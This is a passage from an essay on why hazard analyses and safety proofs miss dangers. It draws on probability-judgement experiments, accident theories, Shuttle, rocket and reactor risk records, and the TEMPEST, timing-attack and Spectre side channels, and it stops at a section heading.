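If B is a catch-all such as "anything else", its support is less than the total its members would have if they appeared separately. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, express this with a weight w, which is normally below one:

s(anything else) = w × (sum of the support for each member)

The car data allow a rough estimate of w. If the percentages from the full tree stand for support, the students' answers imply a weight of about 0.19 in both pruned trees, meaning that a cause missing from the diagram counted for about a fifth as much as it would have if shown. The mechanics' answers imply about 0.35. The formula also reproduces the students' figures for battery, fuel and engine in the first pruned tree to within one percentage point. It fits the mechanics' figures badly, because they more than doubled the share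 of fuel problems but raised the battery's only slightly. Such an uneven shift could come from reclassifying the missing causes, as Hirt and Castellan suggested, or from chance in groups of 13 and 16.

Brenner and Koehler also describe earlier experiments in which the discount grew with the strength of the evidence for the listed possibility. In one, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The five probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but they usually come to more, because people judging one suspect undervalue the others as a group. When the researchers supplied more incriminating evidence against every suspect, the total rose further. If hazard analysts think the same way, studying the listed hazards carefully will make them give even less weight to the unlisted ones.

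Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital physicians about a young woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" averaged 50 per cent on the short list, but the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totalled 69 per cent on the long one. Overlapping categories are a less plausible explanation here than in the car experiment, because the named diagnoses were distinct diseases and the physicians knew the patient had only one.

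Forgetting, too, is only part of the explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged the chance of one outcome: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The averages added up to 164 per cent instead of 100. The physicians all knew that a patient might live for six years, so forgetting cannot explain why they gave too little weight to the outcomes they were not asked about. The question probably drew their attention away from those outcomes.

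The researchers also checked whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked about. When medical students judged the chance of either survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99 per cent. The error disappears here because there are only two possibilities and neither is a mixed group. The length of the list affected what students would do as well as what they believed. In another test, they were less likely to order a brain scan when the case notes named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis (20 per cent) than when the notes also named four more serious ones (32 per cent).

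### When planners must put a number on "somewhere else"

Police search teams divide the search area into segments, estimate the chance that the lost person is in each, and assign the remaining probability to the "rest of the world", a standard category for places their plan leaves out. Hill (2012) writes in *Cognition in the Woods* that the most common reason searches fail to find someone in reasonable time is that the person has left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

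The starting figure matters because planners revise it with Bayes' rule. Suppose searchers cover the whole area and find no one, though they had an 80 per cent chance of finding the missing person if they were there. A planner who initially assigned a 17 per cent probability to the rest of the world should now raise it to 51 per cent. A planner who started at 5 per cent should raise it to only 21 per cent, and may send the teams back over the same ground.

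Hill gave 32 experienced search planners a fictional case of a missing deer hunter. Half of them considered five ways the hunter could have left the search area, and their average estimate of the chance that he was outside it rose from 19 to 22 per cent. The others went through the segments inside the area, and their average estimate fell from 16 to 14 per cent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect. Long experience did not seem to prevent it.

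Other research finds that knowledge reduces the error. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still did not fully correct for it. Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. These results fit the mechanics' figures better than does the claim that experts do no better than students.

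All of these experiments depend on a researcher who knows what is missing. The mechanics knew about ignition systems and could have named them if asked. Nobody in 1957 had a complete tree of nuclear weapons effects from which to remove a branch. The experiments can explain why planners felt comfortable with a short list, but not why a particular effect was left off it.

### Four accounts of why accidents happen

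Sociologists and political scientists have studied this question by looking at accidents. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner examined 84 official accident reports. He found that most disasters had an "incubation period", sometimes lasting years, in which no one noticed or understood a growing number of events that contradicted the accepted view of the danger. The information usually existed, but it was spread among people who did not talk to one another, or came from outsiders whom the experts dismissed.

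One of Turner's main cases was a collision at Hixon, in Staffordshire, in January 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was crawling over a railway crossing when an express train hit it, killing eleven people. The crossing's new automatic barriers gave 24 seconds' warning, but the transporter needed about a minute to get across. In 1966 another vehicle from the same haulage firm had narrowly escaped a train at a similar crossing, and the railway had dismissed the firm's letter about it. The crew at Hixon were worried about the overhead electric wires. Turner called such a hazard a decoy, meaning a real and familiar danger that distracts people from another one.

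The American sociologist Charles Perrow put less weight on missed warnings. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems have so many hidden connections that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, operators have no time to work out what is happening. Slovic and colleagues describe such a connection in the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that losing pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital flight controls.

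Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only whether the valve was receiving power, so the operators thought it had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was minor, but together they led to a partial meltdown. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make such systems less safe, because every device adds connections.

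Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this argument on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control held the rival view that training, backup systems and a strong commitment to safety could make dangerous organisations highly reliable. The arsenal seemed to support this view, since it had never produced an accidental war. But Sagan found a long series of near-accidents in the records and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

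The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near the radar station at Thule so that its crew could report whether the base had really been attacked if the radio links failed. In January 1968 a fire forced the crew to bail out, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the runway with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, it would have looked exactly like the attack the crew was there to confirm. He also thought that organisations learn badly from such events, because officers have reasons to hide mistakes and blame individuals.

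Every test leaves out some feature of the real world. In a 2011 article, the sociologist of technology John Downer argued that engineers can have good reasons for thinking such a feature unimportant and still be wrong. He called the resulting failures epistemic accidents, and they can happen without a complex system or a careless organisation. He discussed an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof in flight in April 1988. Boeing's engineers had expected any crack in the skin to stop at the nearest reinforcing strap, but many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. The engineers had tested a fuselage for far more flights than the aircraft had made, but the test had not reproduced the combination of age, salt air and failing glue.

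### Could better organisation have prevented them?

Turner thought people could often find the missing information before an accident, because in most of his cases somebody already held it. Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in systems that were both complex and tightly coupled, and wanted society to abandon the most dangerous of these systems, including nuclear power. Sagan was almost as pessimistic, though he thought changes in organisation could reduce the danger. Downer agrees with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable but expects them to become rarer. The accidents he describes expose false beliefs, which engineers can then correct in every similar machine. Engineers learn much less from Perrow's accidents, which come from chance combinations of failures.

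Each side can reinterpret the other's favourite case. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Three Mile Island was not a Perrow accident, because a valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked it to warn other plants, but it had not. Hopkins's explanation is close to Turner's account. Aloha can be read the same way, since US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and a passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody.

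These reinterpretations are persuasive, but they have the benefit of hindsight. Turner worked from inquiries written after disasters, when everybody knew which letter or odd reading had mattered. The same offices presumably received many other warnings that came to nothing. To show that an organisation should have acted, one would need to know how many such warnings it received and how much time and money it would have needed to investigate them all.

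### The weapons effects as a test

Bethe's low estimate of the high-altitude pulse seems to fit Downer's account, because it failed for a reason nobody had suspected. But Bethe had warned about the lack of data, so the experimenters could have brought instruments with a wider range. Overconfidence may explain why they did not. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

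The Castle Bravo explosion fits Downer's account better. The bomb's designers trusted a measurement of lithium that had missed a reaction, and before the test they had no particular reason to repeat that measurement rather than any other they relied on.

Turner's idea of an incubation period fits the years between the odd signal from the Yucca test and Longmire's explanation. It also fits the moon alarm at Thule, since people in the same programme already had the missing knowledge. The objection about hindsight applies to Yucca as well, because historians remember that recording for its later importance, and many other strange traces from the test ranges probably did come from faulty equipment or unusual radio conditions.

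Secrecy made some gaps last much longer, as with the Soviet line failures of 1962. Turner would describe this as information in the wrong hands, while Sagan would ask who gained by keeping it there. Neither point explains how the gap in the theory of the pulse began, since the physicists working on it had clearance. Open science also overlooked how smoke from burning cities would affect sunlight, although this could be calculated without secret documents.

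The neglect of fire fits the car experiment least well, because the planners had not forgotten about fire. Eden's account of why they preferred blast, which was easier to calculate, resembles Turner's description of rigid beliefs. The experiment may still help explain how people read the results. Someone who sees a table of blast damage labelled "damage" is in much the same position as a student given a pruned tree, and will tend to underestimate the total.

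Perrow's theory does little to explain any of these omissions, because it is about how faults spread through a system rather than why an effect is missing from a list. It fits the warning network better, where the faulty chip of 1980 produced false attack warnings through a connection the designers had not considered. The alarm went no further because people had time to check it, as Perrow would expect in a system that still had some slack.

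### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful evidence is when somebody first had the missing knowledge. Downer's account is stronger if nobody had it, since better communication would not have helped, and Turner's is stronger if somebody did. The electromagnetic pulse fits Downer's account until the 1958 recording from the Yucca test, and Turner's after that. Fire fits Turner's and Eden's accounts from 1945 onwards. Nuclear winter is harder to place because different specialists understood fires, smoke and volcanic cooling, but apparently nobody had combined their knowledge.

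The record also shows that experts can overlook an effect without secrecy, as they did with smoke. It is much less useful for separating individual psychology from organisational habit, because a planner who undervalued the missing effects would have left the same documents as one whose office never asked about them. The laboratory studies measured how much probability people gave to "everything else", but the published histories of weapons planning contain no such estimate.

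These cases also cannot show how often good organisation prevents an omission, because in all of them something was missed. People rarely write histories of effects that a committee caught in time. Even in a single case, we can only guess whether better organisation would have helped. Longmire might have explained the pulse in 1958 if someone had shown him the signal from Yucca, but he would have had much less information than in 1963.

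## How often do hazard analyses miss what later goes wrong?

Famous omissions such as the high-altitude pulse are not enough to calculate how often analysts miss hazards, because the calculation also requires a count of the hazards they listed and handled correctly.

Comparing old hazard studies with later accidents is an unreliable way to measure what share of hazards the studies missed. Suppose a chemical plant has 100 equally likely ways to have a serious accident. Its analysts list 90 of them, and its engineers eliminate 80 of those. Ten listed and ten unlisted hazards remain, so about half of the later accidents will come from hazards missing from the list, although the analysts missed only a tenth of the hazards. If the engineers had eliminated all 90, every later accident would have come from an unlisted hazard, and the study would have looked useless. The comparison also has a bias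 in the other direction, because it leaves out unlisted hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Planners sometimes foresee a strange danger and analyse it correctly. In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, Edward Teller warned a meeting of physicists in Berkeley that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen. The energy released might set off a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific director of the bomb project, took a train to Chicago to discuss the danger with the physicist Arthur Compton (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Hans Bethe estimated that the probability was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

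Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test. A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. They considered this the most important reaction:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

The helium nucleus shares its energy with the nuclei around it, which pass some of it on to electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the air is transparent to them. The three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger where they were unsure, and still found that at any temperature the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

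"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 report, used the ratio of energy losses to energy production as a safety factor, which shrank as the temperature rose. The report held that only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce dangerous temperatures, but Teller already wanted to build a hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and oxygen nuclei. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. They found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

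The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, writes that the report "fairly definitively refuted" the possibility but did not estimate the risk. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and called for further work.

They also left out a reaction that does happen. Wiescher and Langanke note that neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the answer, because this reaction could not set the air on fire, but it would have mattered to anyone who wanted a complete list of a bomb's effects on the air.

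A safe outcome does not prove that the safety analysis was sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg report in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a significant flaw that experts did not notice at the time. The collider later ran without a disaster.

### The Space Shuttle's changing odds

Comparing predicted risks with later experience avoids some of these problems, because the predictions include the hazards that analysts did list. NASA has an unusually detailed record for the Space Shuttle. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) collected estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

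| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach, with more use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Probabilistic risk assessment of some systems and flight phases | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar to 1995, but without combining the Shuttle's main elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full probabilistic risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

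The Shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest risk model and thirty years of flight experience to calculate the risk of losing the crew on earlier flights. For the first flight, in 1981, the risk was 1 in 12.

The accident record is enough to reject the 1982 estimate. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be less than 1 per cent. The hindsight figure of 1 in 12 is less certain, since it also comes from a model. At that rate, there would have been about two losses on average in the first 25 flights. There was one, Challenger, which is consistent with both 1 in 12 and the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35.

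John Shannon, the Shuttle's programme manager, said in a newspaper interview reposted by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. The 1983 estimate weakens this defence, because it was within a factor of three of Hamlin's figure and came out three years before the Challenger accident. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, NASA had already given up mathematical risk analysis during the Apollo programme because the results were "unacceptably pessimistic". It then designed the Shuttle without such analysis, assuming that good engineering would make it very safe.

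Hamlin found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because engineers had not dealt with its main causes. It then fell by about 40 per cent after the redesign that followed Challenger and by about 35 per cent after Columbia. Between the two accidents, however, the risk rose when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk by about 80 per cent.

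They also tried to estimate how much risk analysts had missed. They replaced the figures for debris strikes and booster failure in Hamlin's model with much lower ones, as if the two accidents had never happened. The difference between the original and revised totals is their estimate of "unknown and underappreciated" risk. Just before Challenger, the total risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. By the 87th flight, it was still about three times what such an assessment would have shown.

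Most of this gap came from wrong estimates of how often failures would occur, rather than from missing failure modes. Before Challenger, engineers knew that the seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather. Before Columbia, they knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore classify both risks as underappreciated rather than unknown. They think tests had exposed most of the previously unknown hazards before the shuttle's first flight, since much of the technology was mature.

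That conclusion follows partly from the method, because removing the lessons of two accidents can reveal only the hazards behind those accidents. Any other hazard missing from the final model is missing from both the higher and the lower figure.

The Shuttle risk assessment initially had at least one real omission, software. Orr (2015) writes that his analysis of dangerous errors in the main flight software eventually led NASA to include software.

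### Why new rockets fail so often

Rocket launches offer a much larger sample. Of 4,378 attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999, 390 failed. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems from that period. Among the 15 that had flown at least five times, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches of the 19 systems.

Risk assessments have tended to miss the added danger of a new rocket's early flights. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that analysts typically model a mature rocket, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its faults. The resulting estimates may be far too optimistic for the first launch, even if they are accurate for the hundredth.

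Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk of early flights was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. For the American Delta, the two were roughly equal. Its designers had started from Thor, an earlier rocket that failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. In each programme, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers corrected each fault that appeared.

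These ratios are weaker evidence than the Shuttle's. Most of the early rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the failure record. They acknowledge that other ways of analysing the same launches give significantly different starting rates. Some early failures must also have been of a familiar kind, such as a badly made valve. An analyst could have listed valve failure without knowing that this design was prone to it.

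### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors have had few severe accidents, but analysts have predicted their risk in great detail. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first full modern probabilistic risk assessment. It estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

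By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

Three accidents are a very small sample. The prediction implies

15,080 / 20,000 ≈ 0.75 accidents

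and, if accidents are independent, the chance of three or more would be about 4 per cent. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the error is very uncertain. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the true rate could be anything from slightly below the prediction to nearly twelve times higher. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the initial risk may have been ten times the prediction, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But their count ends soon after an accident, which makes the rate look higher than it would over a period chosen in advance.

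The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. When the Reactor Safety Study calculated how often a reactor would fail to receive emergency cooling water, it did not allow for inadequate control room instruments like those at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only the third accident, Fukushima, to a known risk. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted rate, so on this reading the excess accidents came from risks the analyses had omitted. For the Shuttle, the excess came mainly from wrong estimates of how often failures would occur.

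Fukushima is hard to classify, though. Analysts knew that a tsunami could strike a coastal plant, but *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) points out that assessments normally considered one reactor at a time and neglected disasters that affect a large area. In 2011 the cores of three neighbouring reactors melted after the same earthquake and tsunami. An assessment of a single reactor would have missed the flood's effect on the whole site.

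Sornette and colleagues make their own comparison using more recent assessments, which put core damage at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years for most plants. Even at the higher rate, one would expect 1 to 1.5 events in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of experience they consider. They count three to five, depending on whether Fukushima is one event or three. This is weak evidence that the assessments are wrong, because with 1.5 events expected, three or more would happen by chance about one time in five.

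The comparison of large radioactive releases is stronger. The assessments imply an expected total of at most 0.15 releases, but there have been at least two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the assessments were right, the chance of two or more would be about 1 per cent. But Chernobyl lacked the kind of containment building found at most Western plants, so its release is weak evidence about whether assessments of those plants are wrong.

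Analysts can get a larger sample by studying precursors, which are events that could have led to an accident but did not. A US review group recommended this in 1978. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Rough estimates from precursors, mainly at Western second-generation plants, suggest that core damage has become much rarer since then and now occurs about as often as current assessments predict.

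Even so, an assessment can get the frequency of internal faults right and still miss most of the risk. In a statistical study of precursors, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) found that factors from outside the system account for 95 per cent of the risk. They calculate that new designs focused on those factors could reduce the frequency of Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors.

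### Are the largest accidents the most underestimated?

Sornette and colleagues argue that risk assessments are especially poor at predicting catastrophes. They used a database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, had compiled it from archives and press reports. The chance that an event would cost at least S dollars followed a power law:

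Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ, with μ ≈ 0.7

Here C is a constant. With this value of μ, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare. Large losses become rare much faster in the curve that Sornette and colleagues took from the 1970s risk studies. Events costing more than a billion dollars have been roughly a hundred times as frequent as that curve implies.

To explain the difference, they describe an accident as a series of steps. After each step the accident continues with probability β, and the next step does Λ times as much additional damage as the last. For large losses this gives a power law with

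μ = |ln β| / ln Λ

The best fit to the risk studies has β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, so μ is about 2.2, and losses ten times as large are about 145 times as rare. The best fit to the actual losses has β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10, so μ is 0.54, somewhat below the measured 0.7, and losses ten times as large are only about 3.5 times as rare. Raising β and Λ by about 5 per cent each makes very rare catastrophes fairly common, because the small differences multiply at every step.

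In this model, an assessment could list every scenario and still badly underestimate catastrophes. But the fit cannot show that this happened, because missing scenarios would also make actual losses larger than predicted. Sornette and colleagues suspect that assessments omit some critical paths because the complexity of real accidents hides them.

They also do not consider the data reliable enough for policy recommendations. The database covers several kinds of nuclear facility and includes the cost of lost production, while the predicted curve is for 100 reactors. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing different things.

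Sornette and colleagues found no significant change over time in the distribution of losses, even though events became about 70 per cent less frequent after Chernobyl. When Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) repeated the analysis in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* with a larger database of 174 events, they found a change around 1980. Among events costing at least $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, but extreme losses became relatively more common. Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60 per cent of all the damage since 1946, so the next large accident could change the result again.

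Specialists in risk assessment reply that the critics overlook the limited scope of these assessments. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the specialists see nothing wrong with the method in general, but say that analysts often apply it only to normal operation or to accidents that begin inside the plant. Sornette and colleagues accept part of this defence. They write that engineers, who have long known that the results do not represent the true risk, use assessments mainly to find weak points in a design, decide where to spend money on safety, and discuss technical questions with regulators.

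Comparing the estimated frequencies of listed accidents works well for finding the weakest part of a single plant, but less well for choosing between designs. Suppose the listed accidents have a frequency of one in 100,000 a year for design A and two in 100,000 for design B, so that A looks twice as safe. If unlisted accidents add five in 100,000 to both, the totals are six and seven in 100,000, and A's advantage is small. If A uses newer technology and has more unlisted accidents than B, it may be the more dangerous design.

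Some people use the results as more than a technical aid. Licensing authorities accept the calculated frequencies after a review, and insurers and participants in political debates sometimes use them. Space agencies compare them with limits on acceptable risk. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel warned that the actual risk of the new Space Launch System rocket and Orion crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

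Benjamin and colleagues conclude from the full range of evidence that unknown and underappreciated risks are commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. The ratio varies from about one to ten, and tends to be high when a project combines new technology with pressure to save time and money. It covers both hazards that analysts never listed and hazards they listed but considered too unlikely. In the main examples, hazards considered too unlikely caused both Shuttle accidents but, among the reactor accidents, perhaps only Fukushima.

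### Do some methods miss less than others?

Engineers have several methods for listing what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if there were, for example, no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look at the commands that people and computers give and ask when each command, or its absence, would be dangerous.

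These starting points make different hazards easy to see. At Three Mile Island, analysts using FMEA would readily have listed a relief valve that stuck open. They would have been less likely to identify the misleading control room light, because it worked as designed. Analysts using STPA ask how an operator could come to give the wrong command, which should lead them to the light more directly.

Comparing two hazard analysis methods on the same system shows which hazards only one of them found, but not which hazards both missed. The number of hazards listed is also a poor measure of quality, because one team may describe as five hazards what another describes as one. The same difficulties arise when a language model does the analysis. If its list matches an expert's, both lists may have the same gaps, and an extra entry is useful only if the failure it describes could really happen.

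Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, argue that existing methods tend to ignore what analysts do not know they are missing. They reviewed more than 30 safety-related topics and compiled a long checklist of possible causes, grouped under people, organisations, technology, processes, information and the environment. They showed that the checklist is practical by demonstrating how analysts could use it with STPA and in an established aircraft safety process, but they did not test whether it would have caught the causes of past accidents.

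Leong and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on a checklist. Theirs lists "cosmological" among the environmental causes. That entry might have prompted the planners of the Thule radar to think about the moon, but they would still have had to work out that radar echoes from it could look like missiles.

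## Can a security model or a proof rule out attacks nobody has listed?

A security proof can rule out attacks nobody has listed, but only if they fit its description of the attacker and the machine. Within that description, it can cover every case of a given kind at once, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody thought to try. A real attacker can use anything the description leaves out.

The one-time tape, a cipher that the US Army and Navy used for teletype messages in the Second World War, shows how much that can matter. The key is a tape of random digits. The machine compares each binary digit of the message M with the next digit of the key K, and sends a 0 if they match and a 1 if they differ. Cryptographers write this as

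C = M ⊕ K

Someone who intercepts C cannot work back to M, because every possible message of that length has exactly one key that would turn it into C, and all keys are equally likely. The probability of each message is therefore the same after the interception as before:

P(M | C) = P(M)

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in the 1940s that no computer, however fast, can break the one-time pad if its users keep the key tapes secret and never use one twice. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees only the ciphertext.

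### The spike on the oscilloscope

The mixer that combined message and key was Bell's 131-B2, which the company had sold to the military as secure. In 1943 a researcher testing one at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory jumped each time the mixer stepped. From those jumps he could read the unencrypted message. The story comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal history by the US National Security Agency. It dates from 1972 and stayed secret until 2008, according to a Wired story circulated on the Information Security News mailing list.

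The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field, so Bell's engineers recorded for an hour from a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from an Army code centre. Three or four hours later they had about 75 per cent of the text. They then built a shielded and filtered mixer, but it was hard to cool and maintain, and the Army would have had to send every machine back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. Taken literally, that zone extended only 50 feet from its centre, so the engineers on Varick Street would have been outside it.

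After the war the staff left, the files were scattered or destroyed, and the problem was apparently forgotten. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 with the same model of mixer and read messages a quarter of a mile down the signal line. NSA specialists then examined every other cipher machine and found that all of them radiated. In rotor machines, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving. Microphones in the room could pick up enough of a machine's sound to reveal the text, and soundproofing made this easier by removing echoes.

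Engineers now use the term *side channel* for such a leak, in which a device reveals information through its physical behaviour. Side channels proved hard to close one at a time. By 1955, engineers had modified teletypewriters to produce one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character.

### Timing and power

Civilian cryptographers mostly discovered side channels for themselves. In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes can reveal a secret key. In ciphers such as RSA, the computer raises a number to a secret power. In the simplest method, it squares a number for each binary digit of the key and does an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. The total time is roughly

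T ≈ k × (time to square) + w × (time to multiply)

where k is the number of digits and w the number of ones. A single total reveals little beyond w. But the time for each step also depends slightly on the numbers involved, so Kocher could compare many measurements with predictions and recover the key digit by digit. Someone who has to guess a 256-digit binary key all at once faces 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, about 10⁷⁷. Someone who can check each digit separately needs at most 512 guesses.

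In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described a similar attack using a chip's power consumption. A chip draws slightly different amounts of current when it handles a 1 and a 0. Random noise hides the difference in a single measurement, but averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If the difference is a hundredth of the noise, averaging about 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to the size of the difference. The NSA had known since the 1950s that power lines could leak information from a cipher machine, but the designers of commercial chips had no access to the agency's files.

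### Spectre and Meltdown

One defence against timing attacks is to write programs that take the same time to run whatever the key. Programmers who do this still rely on a description of the processor, and the usual description was incomplete.

Since the mid-1990s, fast processors have worked ahead when a program reaches a fork before the data that decides its direction has arrived. The processor predicts the direction, continues, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Discarded work never changes the program's results, so this seemed safe, but it does change the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A read from the cache takes a few nanoseconds and one from main memory takes around a hundred, so a program can time its own reads to detect what the processor fetched during the discarded work.

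Several teams found this independently and disclosed two kinds of attack in January 2018. Meltdown affected mainly Intel processors, which briefly computed with data that a program wasn't allowed to read before they blocked the access. In a Spectre attack, the processor guesses wrongly while running the victim's program, causing the program to briefly handle its secrets in a way its code forbids. Operating systems could block Meltdown by hiding their memory from ordinary programs. Spectre was harder to remove because nearly every fast processor makes such guesses.

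Kocher, who helped discover Spectre, had listed the cache in 1996 among the reasons computing times vary. Working ahead was also a standard technique that processor makers openly described. Specialists therefore had both pieces of knowledge for about two decades before anyone publicly connected them. In that respect, Spectre resembles the moon alarm at Thule more than a discovery in new physics.

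### What a correctness proof compares

Spectre illustrates Borning's 1987 warning that a program proved to meet its specification can still fail. Even if engineers had proved that the Thule warning system met its specification, the moon would still have set off the alarm. Borning therefore thought "proof of relative consistency" would be a better name than "proof of correctness".

Such a proof has the form

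A and M ⇒ S

A stands for the assumptions about what reaches the program from outside, M for the model of the machine, and S for the specification. The usual M did not cover Spectre, and S left out the moon.

Two of Borning's other examples show when a proof might help. The Gemini V spacecraft splashed down 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the Sun. If the specification had contained the same mistake, the program could still have been proved correct. In 1979, five nuclear reactors were shut down because an error was discovered in a program for predicting earthquake damage. The program added positive and negative numbers when it should have added their absolute values, so that 5 and −4 came to 1 instead of 9. A proof could have exposed this error if somebody had written down the correct formula separately, but Borning thought that probably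 nobody had.

The moon example also makes proof look slightly less useful than it is. Suppose the specification had required an alarm only when missiles were coming, which is what the Air Force wanted. Nobody could have proved from the program alone that it met this specification, because its only input was echoes. To complete the proof, an engineer would have had to add to A the assumption that only missiles return echoes of this pattern. If someone who had bounced signals off the moon had seen that assumption, they might have objected to it.

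### Where verified software has failed

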